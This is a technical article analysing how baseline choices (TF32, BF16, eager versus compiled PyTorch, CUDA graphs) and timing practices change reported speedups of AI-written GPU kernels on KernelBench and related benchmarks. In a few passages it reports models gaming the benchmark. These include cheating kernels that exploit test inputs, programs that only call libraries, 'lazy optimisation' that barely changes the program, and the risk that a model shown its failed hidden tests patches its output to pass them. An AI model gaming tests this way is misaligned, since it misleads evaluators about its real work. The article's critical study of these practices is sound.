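The same cancellation applies to geometric means over the same tasks. The Level 2 mean fell from 1.67× to 0.88× because PyTorch became 1.9 times as fast on the average task, and the mean speedup of any other kernels for those tasks would shrink by the same factor on this GPU. If the tasks in the "baseline only" and "both" columns account for the whole change, PyTorch became about five times as fast on each of them at both Level 1 and Level 2, which is plausible for hardware with a peak ratio of 7.4.

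The gain is so uneven because, as NVIDIA explains, TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, and all traffic to and from memory stays at 32 bits. If matrix multiplication takes a share f of the baseline's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole baseline becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With s = 5, a task that spends 90% of its time multiplying matrices speeds up 3.6 times, and one that spends half its time on it speeds up 1.7 times. An elementwise operation doesn't change.

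GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU, an activation function, is a good example of a speedup on an elementwise operation. The PyTorch program computes the formula step by step, so eager mode launches seven kernels. GPT-5.5's kernel does the whole computation in one pass and is 8.5× faster. TF32 doesn't accelerate elementwise operations, and the kernel passed all the stricter tests, so its speedup holds under all four conditions.

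The new baseline probably didn't change the scores for convolutions, even though Zhang and colleagues group them with matrix multiplications. Level 1 contains dozens of convolutions, but the new baseline strongly affected only 16 of its 100 tasks. This fits PyTorch's defaults, which already allowed convolutions to use TF32 in the original baseline.

### The rerun in BF16

Zhang and colleagues then ran the whole test in BF16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as FP32 and 7 bits of mantissa. PyTorch uses tensor cores for BF16 by default, so the baseline used them too. The models wrote new kernels from a prompt that included an instruction to optimise for BF16. The reference program and the inputs were in BF16, and the error tolerance rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

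GPT-5.5's results in the two runs, both with the stricter tests, were:

| Level | Speedup, TF32 baseline | Tasks solved | Speedup, BF16 baseline | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90× | 99.0% | 0.90× | 93.0% |
| 2 | 0.85× | 99.0% | 1.63× | 84.5% |
| 3 | 0.92× | 96.0% | 1.12× | 82.0% |

Five of the seven models averaged above 1× at Level 2, and three did at Level 3. So despite the fall to 0.88×, these models can write kernels faster than PyTorch's when PyTorch uses tensor cores. They did so in BF16, the kind of format most current AI work uses.

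The BF16 score covers 82 of the 97 Level 2 tasks, compared with 96 in the TF32 run, and the missing tasks may well be hard. Leaving them out probably inflates the 1.63× score somewhat without accounting for the whole speedup, because the 14 extra tasks in the TF32 run would have to average less than 0.06×, or about 17 times slower than PyTorch, to bring the score down to 1×.

At Level 1, no model reached 1× in either run. A single operation leaves little to fuse, and cuBLAS is hard to beat at matrix multiplication.

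### Whether the kernels used the same precision as the baseline

One model averages 0.85× on a set of tasks in TF32 and 1.63× in BF16, even though it uses much the same kind of fusion in both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. BF16 multiplication runs at twice the TF32 rate on the H200. (Their paper gives both rates at double NVIDIA's figures, but the ratio is right.) If multiplication takes half as long and memory traffic stays the same, fusion saves a larger share of the total time because it reduces that traffic.

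BF16 also halves memory traffic, as NVIDIA notes in comparing 16-bit formats with TF32, because each number takes two bytes instead of four. Arithmetic time and traffic therefore shrink together, and the balance between them hardly changes.

A mismatch in precision would explain the gap better. Suppose a task consists of a matrix multiplication, which takes 5 ms in FP32 or 1 ms in TF32, and some smaller steps, which take 0.4 ms in eager mode or 0.1 ms when one kernel does them all. A model leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS and fuses the rest. With these invented times, the same piece of work can get four different speedups:

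| | FP32 baseline (5.4 ms) | TF32 baseline (1.4 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| New kernel multiplies in FP32 (5.1 ms) | 1.06× | 0.27× |
| New kernel multiplies in TF32 (1.1 ms) | 4.91× | 1.27× |

Only the 1.06× and 1.27× figures come from matched comparisons. Zhang and colleagues are concerned about the 4.91× case, in which a kernel that just calls cuBLAS appears to be far faster than PyTorch. It can appear so only if the call uses TF32. If the call uses full FP32, the original baseline was the matched one, and the new baseline makes a slightly faster kernel look much slower.

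They don't report whether the TF32 setting was on when they timed the generated kernels. They describe substituting a new baseline time without changing the existing harness, which suggests that they kept the old kernel times. Two of their examples also suggest this.

One is a Level 2 task that multiplies matrices, adds a bias, applies two activations and normalises the result. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the other steps. Its speedup was 0.21× against the TF32 baseline and 1.70× in BF16. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the TF32 baseline spends about 0.8 ms on the multiplication and 0.15 ms on everything else, so the new kernel would take about 4.5 ms. If its multiplication also took 0.8 ms, the fused steps would have to take 3.7 ms, which is unlikely because they replace only 0.15 ms of work. A multiplication in full FP32 would take about five times as long as in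 TF32, or 4 ms, which would account for nearly all of the kernel's time.

Their estimates don't support the memory-traffic explanation either. Removing the smaller steps altogether would give a speedup of at most 1.19× in TF32, far from the measured 0.21×, and at most 1.38× in BF16, below the measured 1.70×.

In the other example, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote a three-layer network to store its weights already transposed, but left the multiplications to PyTorch. The rewrite scored 0.26×. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to copying parameters, but the code prepares the weights once, during set-up, so the timed runs shouldn't include the copying. Timing an FP32 multiplication against a TF32 baseline would produce about this score.

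The spread of results also fits. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 63 tasks but still averaged 0.85×. On the 33 tasks where its kernels were correct but slower than the baseline, it must have averaged 0.62× or less, and well below that if the wins were sizeable. The typical kernel at this level was faster than PyTorch, and a minority of much slower kernels pulled the average down, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the typical kernel as modestly slower.

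When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5 solved 83 Level 1 tasks instead of 99, and its average speedup on them rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The 16 lost tasks must have averaged about 0.16× or less. The researchers attribute the losses to operations that add up many numbers, where rounding errors build up.

But 16 is also the number of Level 1 tasks that the TF32 baseline strongly affected, and 0.16× is roughly what an FP32 multiplication scores against TF32. If the tensor cores cut off the extra bits, as PyTorch's description implies, then multiplying matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1 gives results about 0.07% too small. An accurate FP32 kernel would then differ from a TF32 reference by more than the strict tolerance but less than the loose one. The paper doesn't list the lost tasks, so the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

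None of this proves that most of the kernels ran in FP32. Some surely used tensor cores already, and the TF32 baseline is a fair comparison for those. Turning TF32 on for the remaining kernels could only make them faster, so 0.88× is best read as a lower limit on what GPT-5.5 would score with both sides in TF32. Timing the same kernels again with TF32 on throughout would give the actual score.

### Whether TF32 is a fair baseline for a 32-bit task

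Even with identical settings, the prompt may lead models to use a different precision from the baseline. It shows a program in 32-bit arithmetic and asks for a faster equivalent, without mentioning that the baseline will use lower precision. A model might therefore keep full FP32 throughout, which many engineers would think reasonable. On a pure matrix multiplication at the H200's peak rates, a perfect FP32 kernel scores 0.14× against a perfect TF32 one, so the low score would be a poor measure of skill.

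However, KernelBench has long let kernels use lower precision as long as their outputs stay within the tolerance. KernelBench's developers state this rule in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, and they benefit from it. Their best convolution kernel computes in FP16, another 16-bit format, on tensor cores and runs 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's 32-bit convolution. It's hard to see why the baseline shouldn't be allowed to use lower precision too.

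The same post shows how much easier a 32-bit baseline is to beat. The lab's AI-written FP32 matrix multiplication ran at 101.3% of PyTorch's speed, while its FP16 version ran at 52%. Its FP16 kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, ran at 9%. The lab's explanation is that FP32 is less common in modern work and chip makers tune it less.

Zhang and colleagues defend TF32 as what practitioners actually get on modern GPUs, at a negligible loss of accuracy, but this is true only of practitioners who turn it on. PyTorch recommends the setting for most networks but leaves it off by default, so a user who never changes it would see the speedups that the old baseline measured. The best argument for the new baseline is that this user could get most of the gain on matrix multiplications with one line of code, without an AI-written kernel.

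They also accept that their baseline penalises models that hand operations to cuBLAS when appropriate, and they regard this as intended. The penalty is easiest to justify when a submission only calls cuBLAS. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists calling PyTorch or cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel among the ways that models game the benchmark. A kernel that leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS and fuses the remaining operations is different, because this is often the best design available. With TF32 enabled on both sides, it would keep any gain from fusion, as in the 1.27× case above, so a score of 0.27× penalises it for the difference in TF32 settings.

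Other benchmarks avoid the mismatch in different ways. KernelQuest, a benchmark from the AI company Turing, forbids TF32 and other reduced precision on 32-bit tasks. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) uses BF16 for everything, so both the generated kernels and the baseline have access to tensor cores by default. BF16 seems better for predicting value in current AI systems, while a ban on reduced precision suits programs that need the extra precision. Either works if the model is told the rule and the baseline follows it too.

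### One GPU, no feedback and ten timed runs

Zhang and colleagues tested only inference, and only on the H200, so they don't claim that the numbers apply to training or to other chips. The fivefold gain in particular depends on the ratio between a GPU's FP32 and TF32 rates. NVIDIA GPUs older than the Ampere generation of 2020 have no TF32 mode, so on those GPUs the new baseline would be the same as the old one.

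The lack of feedback matters more for judging the models than for judging the baseline. Ten rounds of feedback more than doubled DeepSeek R1's count of wins on the original KernelBench, and Zhang and colleagues likewise expect that models given compiler errors and test results would solve more tasks and write faster kernels. A model given a timing profile might also detect that its multiplication was running outside the tensor cores. They left feedback out to isolate the model's own ability, and they warn that a model given the list of hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Better kernels would raise the scores under both baselines, but the factor of 1.9 between the baselines at Level 2 would remain.

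Three warm-up runs and ten timed runs are few. Ouyang and colleagues timed each program 100 times, and the BF16 experiment just mentioned uses five warm-up runs and 100 timed ones. Ouyang and colleagues saw single runs vary by up to 3%. With 3% variation, the mean of ten runs is uncertain by about 1%. Over nearly a hundred tasks such errors mostly cancel, so random noise can't produce a fall from 1.67× to 0.88×, though it can determine whether a single kernel at 1.01× counts as faster than the baseline.

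A systematic timing fault would be more damaging, and repeating the measurement wouldn't remove it. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes a home-made timing loop that paused between runs. The pauses let the GPU's clock speed drop, and the researchers withdrew a real result before they found the cause.

Some incorrect kernels also passed the stricter tests. Two language models reviewed the 453 surviving fast kernels, and both flagged the same six. Two of these were the size-specialised kernels described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues judged the other four to be cheating. New kernels for those four tasks, written from prompts that left out the test inputs, no longer used the tricks. One model also flagged eight kernels that the other did not, all for transposed convolutions. Zhang and colleagues found that these eight used faulty algebra, but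 their results happened to stay within the tolerance. Together with the four cheating kernels, that makes at least 12 doubtful kernels, under 3% of the wins, so they can't have raised the scores by much.

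## Tests against eager PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and vendor libraries

Zhang and colleagues made the PyTorch baseline faster by allowing TF32, but they ran it in eager mode. Compiling the same program with torch.compile also takes one line of code. Compilation makes some programs several times as fast, makes no difference to others, and slows a few down.

### What compilation changes

torch.compile generates its fused kernels mostly in Triton, a Python-based language for writing GPU kernels. In some modes it also launches them through a CUDA graph.

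*Deep Learning Compilers* compares eager and compiled versions of five small programs on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Both versions used full FP32, so none of the gain comes from lower precision. Each time is the median of 50 runs after 10 warm-up runs. The last column divides the time of the first call, which includes compilation, by the time each later call saves.

| Program | Eager (ms) | Compiled (ms) | Speedup | First call (s) | Calls to break even |
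|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of elementwise operations | 1.101 | 0.134 | 8.21× | 1.8 | 1,843 |
| Layer normalisation with elementwise steps | 0.626 | 0.141 | 4.43× | 0.7 | 1,458 |
| Two convolutions with batch normalisation | 0.820 | 0.734 | 1.12× | 2.5 | 28,626 |
| Two-layer network | 2.154 | 2.142 | 1.01× | 1.1 | about 87,000 |
| Attention | 3.140 | 3.150 | 1.00× | 0.6 | never |

The first two programs consist mostly of small steps, which the compiler can fuse. The last two spend most of their time in kernels tuned by experts, which the compiler does not change.

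Eager PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and cuBLAS are almost the same baseline for a program that spends nearly all its time in one large matrix multiplication. A separate library baseline is a harder test when the library has a single fused call for the program's whole chain of operations.

Suppose a model writes a single kernel that fuses every step of the elementwise chain in the table. Its threads read memory in an inefficient order, so it moves data at half the rate of the compiler's kernel and takes 0.268 ms.

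- **Against eager mode:** 1.101 / 0.268 = 4.11×
- **Against compiled code:** 0.134 / 0.268 = 0.50×

With an eager baseline, this kernel counts as a success under both fast_1 and fast_2. With a compiled baseline it fails both. The two speedups are related by

speedup over compiled = speedup over eager / (eager time / compiled time)

To beat the compiler, a kernel must be more than 8.21× faster than eager mode on the elementwise chain, but only more than 1.01× faster on the two-layer network. A kernel with a 2× speedup over eager mode would therefore be slower than compiled code on the chain and almost twice as fast on the network. No single factor converts speedups over eager mode into speedups over compiled code.

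### KernelBench's own compiled results

Ouyang and colleagues scored their early-2025 kernels against eager PyTorch and five compiled configurations, all on an L40S. They left compilation time out of the measurement. PyTorch's compiler has four main modes:

- **default** fuses operations and generates kernels.
- **reduce-overhead** adds CUDA graphs.
- **max-autotune** also tries more kernels for matrix multiplications and convolutions, and uses CUDA graphs.
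- **max-autotune-no-cudagraphs** does the same search without the graphs.

The fifth configuration replays a CUDA graph but does not use the compiler's generated kernels. The table gives fast_1 for the two best models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1. Each model's kernels are the same in every row.

| Baseline | R1, Level 1 | R1, Level 2 | R1, Level 3 | o1, Level 1 | o1, Level 2 | o1, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
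| Eager | 12% | 36% | 2% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| default | 38% | 37% | 2% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| reduce-overhead | 42% | 28% | 0% | 34% | 8% | 2% |
| max-autotune | 42% | 29% | 0% | 34% | 8% | 4% |
| max-autotune-no-cudagraphs | 38% | 32% | 4% | 30% | 19% | 6% |
| CUDA graph only | 42% | 52% | 0% | 33% | 37% | 26% |

At Level 1, the compiled baseline was much easier to beat than eager mode for all seven models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, although one would expect it to be harder. In total, R1 beat eager mode on 49 of 250 tasks and default compilation on 76. They attribute the Level 1 result to overhead that compiled code adds each time it runs. For example, it first checks that the inputs still have the shapes and number formats that the compiler assumed. Compilation gains little from fusion when a task is a single operation, and many of the original Level 1 tasks were so short that a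 few extra microseconds made a difference.

At Level 2, where there is more to fuse, the two baselines that combine generated kernels with CUDA graphs were the hardest to beat, and CUDA graphs alone were the easiest. R1 beat CUDA graphs alone on 52 tasks and eager mode on 36, so PyTorch must have run slower with CUDA graphs than in eager mode on at least 16 tasks.

The baseline also affects how far apart the models appear. At Level 2, R1 beat eager mode on 1.5 times as many tasks as o1 did, and it beat max-autotune on 3.6 times as many.

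Ouyang and colleagues used eager PyTorch for the rest of their analysis because the compiled results varied so much between configurations. That's a fair reason to prefer a simpler baseline. The variation also makes a score against torch.compile hard to interpret without the name of the mode.

### A comparison of the compile modes

Pramodith B's *Are you using the right baseline for your kernel benchmarks?* (April 2026) tested whether max-autotune is the toughest setting to beat, as its name suggests. He noted that popular open-source kernel projects usually compare against eager mode, default compilation or max-autotune.

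He timed 23 workloads on an H100 with PyTorch 2.9.1, including normalisation layers, small networks, loss functions and parts of image generators. Eighteen ran at both sizes typical of prefill, when a language model reads a prompt (16 sequences of 2,048 tokens), and sizes typical of decoding, when it generates one token at a time (64 sequences of one token). The other five don't change with these sizes, so each counts once, making 41 cases in total.

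Every combination of case and mode ran in a new process, so nothing compiled for one test could affect another. After compilation, each process made 20 warm-up calls, warmed up for another 100 ms, and then did timed runs for about a second. The result for each combination is the median of its timed runs. The table shows how often each mode was the fastest.

| Mode | Prefill (23 cases) | Decoding (18 cases) |
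|---|---|---|
| max-autotune-no-cudagraphs | 17 | 8 |
| default | 4 | 10 |
| max-autotune | 1 | 0 |
| Eager | 1 | 0 |
| reduce-overhead | 0 | 0 |

On average, the two leading modes were nearly twice as fast as eager mode at prefill sizes and about 1.68× and 1.69× as fast at decoding sizes. Max-autotune and reduce-overhead were slower than eager mode on average at decoding sizes, so a developer who reports beating max-autotune on small inputs may have beaten a baseline that was slower than eager mode.

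Pramodith B attributes this to CUDA graphs, the only difference between max-autotune and its no-cudagraphs version. In his measurements, replaying a graph took at least about 0.02 ms, no matter how little work the graph contained. The ReLU task in the original KernelBench took 0.013 ms on an H100. If the minimum replay time is 0.02 ms, a new kernel that matched eager mode on that task would show a speedup of about 1.5× over a baseline with CUDA graphs.

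These results apply to operations timed in isolation, which have few launches for a CUDA graph to replace. A whole language model has many more, which is why CUDA graphs did speed up text generation in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*. The best baseline mode for a kernel can therefore differ from the best one for the program around it.

The choice between the two leading modes matters less, because the winner was on average 2% to 8% faster, depending on the input sizes and on which mode won. Either mode is an adequate baseline for testing a claimed speedup of 1.5×, but a kernel that is 5% faster than one mode may well be slower than the other.

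### Newer models against compiled code

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained two models to write Triton kernels and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They ran KernelBench on H100s against both eager and compiled PyTorch. At Level 2, the baseline more than halved every model's share of wins:

| Model | fast_1, eager | fast_1, compiled | fast_1.2, eager | fast_1.2, compiled |
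|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 0.8% |

Claude drops from first place to last on fast_1, but the models are only a few points apart in either column, so chance could account for the new order. The overall fall is much larger than the gaps between models. More than a quarter of GPT-5's attempts were over 1.2 times as fast as eager mode, but almost none were over 1.2 times as fast as compiled code.

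Part of the reason is what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation, in which a model replaces one minor operation with a new kernel and leaves the rest to PyTorch. In one of their examples, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. Such a program runs at almost exactly the same speed as eager PyTorch, and a tiny gain is enough to pass fast_1. It rarely passes against a compiled baseline, because the compiler has fused the operations that the model left unchanged.

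At Level 1, GPT-5's fast_1 barely changed, from 19.5% to 18.6%, so compilation no longer made the baseline easier to beat on these tasks. Newer compilers, longer-running tasks or a different GPU could explain the difference from the early results.

Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, provide the clearest measurement of how much of a gain over eager mode comes from the compiler. Their system, built at the software company Red Hat, uses AI agents to find improvements on compiled code. They ran it on all 250 KernelBench tasks on H200s, with autotuning enabled in the baseline. These are their geometric mean speedups:

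| Level | torch.compile over eager | KernelOPT over eager | KernelOPT over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22× | 1.72× | 1.40× |
| 2 | 1.56× | 1.79× | 1.15× |
| 3 | 1.43× | 1.56× | 1.07× |

The system seems to do best against eager PyTorch at Level 2, but it does best against compiled PyTorch at Level 1, where the compiler has little to fuse.

When the agents found nothing better, the task counted as 1× against torch.compile. In the eager comparison, it received whatever speedup the compiler had achieved. A system that only compiled each program would therefore have reported a 1.56× speedup over eager mode at Level 2 without writing a single kernel. On a logarithmic scale, where successive speedups add up, the compiler accounts for about three quarters of the 1.79×. (The eager figures omit 12 tasks that lack timings, so the columns don't multiply exactly.)

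The agents beat compiled code by more than 3% on 70 of the 250 tasks, and their median speedup over it was about 1× at every level. Some of the wins came from lower precision. Poddar and colleagues found 17 successful kernels that used or may have used reduced-precision matrix arithmetic. Counting only those 17 kernels as 1× lowers the average speedups over torch.compile at the three levels to 1.14×, 1.07× and 1.04×.

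### Embedding lookups and hand-written kernels

The gap can be larger outside KernelBench. An embedding lookup, a common operation in recommendation systems, fetches selected rows from a large table of numbers. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, compilation alone cut the time for such lookups from 0.182 to 0.044 ms, a speedup of about 4.1×. A new kernel that took 0.06 ms would be about three times as fast as eager PyTorch but slower than the compiled version of the original program.

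Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares PyTorch code compiled with max-autotune against several kinds of Triton kernel, including hand-written and AI-written ones. It tests matrix multiplication, layer normalisation, and matrix multiplication followed by GELU, all in BF16. The tests ran on two consumer and two data-centre GPUs from different vendors, with 25 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs. The AI-written kernels came from KernelLLM, a language model trained to write Triton, and Makora Generate, an online service.

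For matrix multiplication, compiled code matched or beat the hand-written kernels, while the AI-written kernels generally ran at 0.5× to 0.8× the speed of the autotuned code.

The other operations gave less consistent results. On one data-centre GPU, Makora's layer normalisation reached 982 gigabytes per second, 2.6 times the rate of the alternatives. For multiplication with GELU, compiled code was among the fastest on one data-centre GPU, at about 375 to 380 trillion operations per second, but a KernelLLM kernel was fastest in another test, at 215 trillion. Compiled code was the most dependable choice overall, though not always the fastest.

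Red Hat took its hand-written kernels from Triton's tutorials, with small changes, to represent an ordinary engineer's starting point. Matching them doesn't show that a compiler or a model can match an expert who has tuned a kernel for one GPU. The comparison also disadvantages the AI-written kernels, which were fixed and generalised for other input sizes but not automatically tuned for each size.

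### CUDA graphs as a hidden source of gain

A project that writes new kernels often changes other parts of the program too. For example, a language model generating text keeps a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens. If the cache grows with every token, the data's shapes change. A static cache reserves a fixed amount of memory in advance, so the shapes stay constant and the program can record one CUDA graph and reuse it. This can save a lot of time even if the kernels stay the same.

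*Review request*, a July 2026 post on PyTorch's developer forum, argues that this accounts for much of the gain in some public projects. Its author reproduced two cases, using the models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-TTS, and found that most of the improvement came from static caches, graph capture and batching. A well-configured torch.compile baseline matched or beat the version with custom kernels. The author asks PyTorch's compiler developers to check whether the baselines are fair. The argument is plausible, but the post contains no timings, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

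The arithmetic is easy to illustrate with invented numbers:

| Program | Without CUDA graph (ms) | With CUDA graph (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 10 | 6 |
| Custom kernel added | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Comparing the first program with the last gives a speedup of 10/5.5, or 1.82×. The custom kernel contributes 6/5.5, or 1.09×, when both versions use a graph, but appears to contribute 10/8.5, or 1.18×, when neither does. The speedup is larger without graphs because fusion saves launches, most of whose overhead a CUDA graph would have removed anyway. Timing all four versions would show how much the two improvements overlap.

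*PyGraph* (2025), which improves PyTorch's support for CUDA graphs, uses compiled PyTorch both with and without graphs as baselines. The distinction is especially important here because the main evaluation concentrates on 20 applications, out of 183, that stand to benefit from graphs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, compared one set of AI-written KernelBench programs with four baselines on an A100. The mean speedup was 3.12× over the default baseline, 2.77× over torch.compile, 2.88× over its reduce-overhead mode and 2.81× over CUDA graphs. They also released CUDA-graph versions of the KernelBench programs for use as baselines.

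The choice of baseline seems to matter much less here than in the work by Poddar and colleagues. But a few very large speedups dominate the mean, and changing how PyTorch launches its kernels has little effect on speedups of that size. A 120× speedup on one of 250 tasks adds almost 0.5 to the mean by itself. The median speedup over the default baseline was only 1.42×.

### Arguments over the right baseline

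Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping eager mode as the baseline in their stricter version of KernelBench. First, torch.compile doesn't work on all code, and they give programs whose steps depend on the data as an example. Second, KernelBench already uses eager mode as its baseline, and they wanted to correct the existing test instead of replacing it. Third, they consider whether a kernel beats eager PyTorch a separate question from whether it beats the compiler, and they were asking only the first.

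The first reason is weak for KernelBench itself. Poddar and colleagues obtained both eager and compiled timings for 238 of the 250 tasks, and a benchmark could use the eager timing wherever compilation fails. Continuity with older results is a better reason, although switching to TF32 already breaks that continuity for tasks with large matrix multiplications.

Zhang and colleagues add that an eager baseline favors the models. Kernels that lose to eager PyTorch on average would normally do worse against a good compiled baseline, and kernels that beat it may not beat the compiler. In BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup over eager mode at Level 2. On the same type of GPU, Poddar and colleagues found that torch.compile alone averaged 1.56× at that level. The number formats and task sets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but GPT-5.5's kernels may have gained little or nothing over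 the compiler.

The main argument for a compiled baseline is that compiling takes little time or effort. Compiling the small programs in the first table took 0.5 to 2.5 seconds each, while the search by Poddar and colleagues used about 1,100 GPU-hours, or more than four per KernelBench task. It makes little sense to credit such a search with a gain that a user could get from one line of code. Zhang and colleagues accept this elsewhere in their paper, describing compilers as the practical performance floor that AI-written kernels must beat to be valuable.

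A short-lived program may finish before compiled code has saved as much time as compiling took, as the break-even counts show. Eager mode is then the realistic alternative to a custom kernel, but the kernel also has to make up for the time spent developing and compiling it.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one score to measure both a model's skill and its kernel's usefulness. A model that fuses five operations correctly has shown skill, even if a compiler can do the same, and a comparison with eager PyTorch reflects that. A developer who claims that the kernel is useful to someone running the program many times needs to compare it with compiled code.

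Another option is to use the fastest of several baselines. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* compares each kernel with the fastest of eager mode, a fresh compiled run and earlier compiled timings from the same hardware. Pramodith B likewise recommends trying all the compile modes and keeping the best.

Comparing against the fastest baseline on each task avoids the odd results in the early KernelBench scores. R1 beat default compilation on 38% of Level 1 tasks but eager mode on only 12%. Against the faster of the two on each task, it can't have won more than 12%. The rule also removes the temptation to choose a slow baseline.

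Comparing a new kernel against the fastest of several baselines takes more compilation time and is slightly unfair to the kernel. If several baselines are equally fast, random variation will make one of them look faster, and that measurement becomes the baseline time. An evaluator can fix this by choosing the baseline in one set of runs and timing it again in another. For most claims, the bias should be much smaller than the error from choosing a bad compile mode.

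### Kernels that call cuBLAS

The new program may itself call a vendor library, whatever the baseline. KernelBench's original prompt allows this, but evaluators disagree about how much credit such programs deserve.

*CudaForge* (2025), a rival kernel-writing system, criticises *CUDA-L1* on this point. Nine of the ten programs with the largest reported speedups in *CUDA-L1* contained no custom CUDA kernel and relied on PyTorch's own operations. The top two show why a blanket rule is difficult:

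- The largest speedup, 120.3×, was on Level 2 task 83. This is one of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues excluded because the correct output is always zero.
- The second largest, 64.4×, was on a Level 1 task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so scaling each row of the other matrix gives the same answer with far less arithmetic.

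The first exploits a faulty task. The second is a legitimate improvement that would help anyone who had written the slow version, but it shows good algebra rather than skill at writing kernels.

Li and colleagues can therefore reasonably count the second as an optimisation, and a benchmark for kernel writing can reasonably exclude it. Liu and colleagues exclude such programs by marking any program that runs no Triton kernel as incorrect. This rule doesn't exclude lazy optimisation, where a program runs a new kernel that does almost nothing, so during training they also measured the share of GPU time spent in generated kernels. They discarded examples with a share below 30% and kept all those above 40%.

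That measure can penalise good engineering. In the earlier invented example with TF32 on both sides, the program that used cuBLAS for its multiplication was 1.27 times as fast as eager PyTorch. But its generated kernel took only 0.1 ms of the 1.1 ms total, or 9%, so this training filter would discard the program. A model could raise that share by replacing cuBLAS with its own slower multiplication.

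Poddar and colleagues instead tell their agents that library calls are extremely hard to beat and discourage rewriting them without strong evidence. When their system improves individual kernels in compiled code, it leaves the library calls in place. This is sensible if the aim is a faster program. The compiled baseline makes the same calls, so they don't contribute to the speedup.

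## Experiments on warm-up, caches and processor overhead

Even with a fair baseline, a harness can produce the wrong speedup if it times the two programs under different conditions. Several developers have tested this by timing the same kernel in different ways. Most of their results are for kernels that run for about 100 microseconds or less, where a delay of a few microseconds makes a visible difference.

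### First-run costs

The first use of an operation can take more than a hundred times as long as the next. Menlo's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a guide by engineers who write kernels for serving language models, quotes an example from a PyTorch tutorial. Two short programs compute the same dot products, one by multiplying and summing, the other by batched matrix multiplication.

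| Program | First measurement (µs) | Second measurement (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then sum | 27.6 | 25.3 |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 2,775.5 | 22.4 |

The matrix version is 100 times slower than the other program in the first measurements, but 1.13 times as fast in the second. Menlo explains that most of the extra time goes into loading cuBLAS kernels for the first time.

A warm-up run removes this overhead from the timings, and reporting the median limits its effect if there is no warm-up. If a harness times 100 calls, of which the first takes 2,775.5 µs and the others 22.4 µs each, the mean is 49.9 µs, more than double the normal time, but the median is still 22.4 µs. With ten timed calls, the mean would be 297.7 µs.

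The error from skipping warm-up doesn't cancel out in the speedup, because the two programs may have different first-run overhead. If the baseline calls cuBLAS and the new kernel doesn't, a harness without warm-up adds the library's loading time only to the baseline, and the new kernel looks much faster than it is.

### Compiling a kernel before timing it

A harness often times the reference program, then compiles the new kernel and times it. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano showed that compiling between the two timings can slow the new kernel's first runs. He works at Wafer, a vendor that publishes its own kernel benchmarks.

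Compilation took about 30 seconds on his machine, which had an NVIDIA B200 GPU. During that time Linux moved the Python process to a different CPU core. To launch a kernel, the CPU reads data structures that it normally keeps in the core's own cache. The new core's cache doesn't contain them, so launches are slower until the core has fetched them from main memory.

Arellano tested this explanation by pinning the process, which means forcing it to stay on one core during compilation. The times are for one fused kernel, in microseconds:

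| Warm-up runs | Process free to move | Process pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.07 | 19.34 |
| 100 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| 500 | 18.48 | 18.47 |

Without warm-up, the move nearly doubled the measured time. After 100 warm-up runs it made no difference.

In a separate test, the reference kernel took 16.39 µs before compilation. The new kernel took 23.64 µs with no warm-up (a speedup of 0.69×) and 18.45 µs after ten warm-up runs (0.89×). Arellano describes the new kernel as 12% faster than the reference once warm, but by his own figures it is 13% slower, so the missing warm-up only exaggerated the slowdown.

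The same 5.2 µs delay could hide a real speedup if the kernel were slightly faster. With a true time of 15 µs, the kernel would measure 0.81× instead of the correct 1.09×. This error makes the new kernel look slower, so not every harness fault favors AI-written code.

An evaluator can't correct for this delay by subtracting a fixed amount, because it varied between tests. It was 17.6 µs in the first test and 5.2 µs in the second. In a third test, which compiled two kernels before timing, it was only 0.7 µs, although Arellano says that compiling more kernels makes the problem worse.

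Where pinning isn't possible, he recommends at least 5,000 warm-up runs. Far fewer were enough in his two tests, where the times had recovered by 10 runs in one and by 100, the next number he tried, in the other. But 5,000 runs of a kernel this short take less than a tenth of a second, so the extra runs do no harm. He didn't test any number between zero and 10, so it's unclear whether the three warm-up runs in the original KernelBench would be enough.

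The problem nearly disappears on longer tasks. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged KernelBench's inputs, it aimed for running times of at least one millisecond, and even a delay of 17.6 µs is less than 2% of that.

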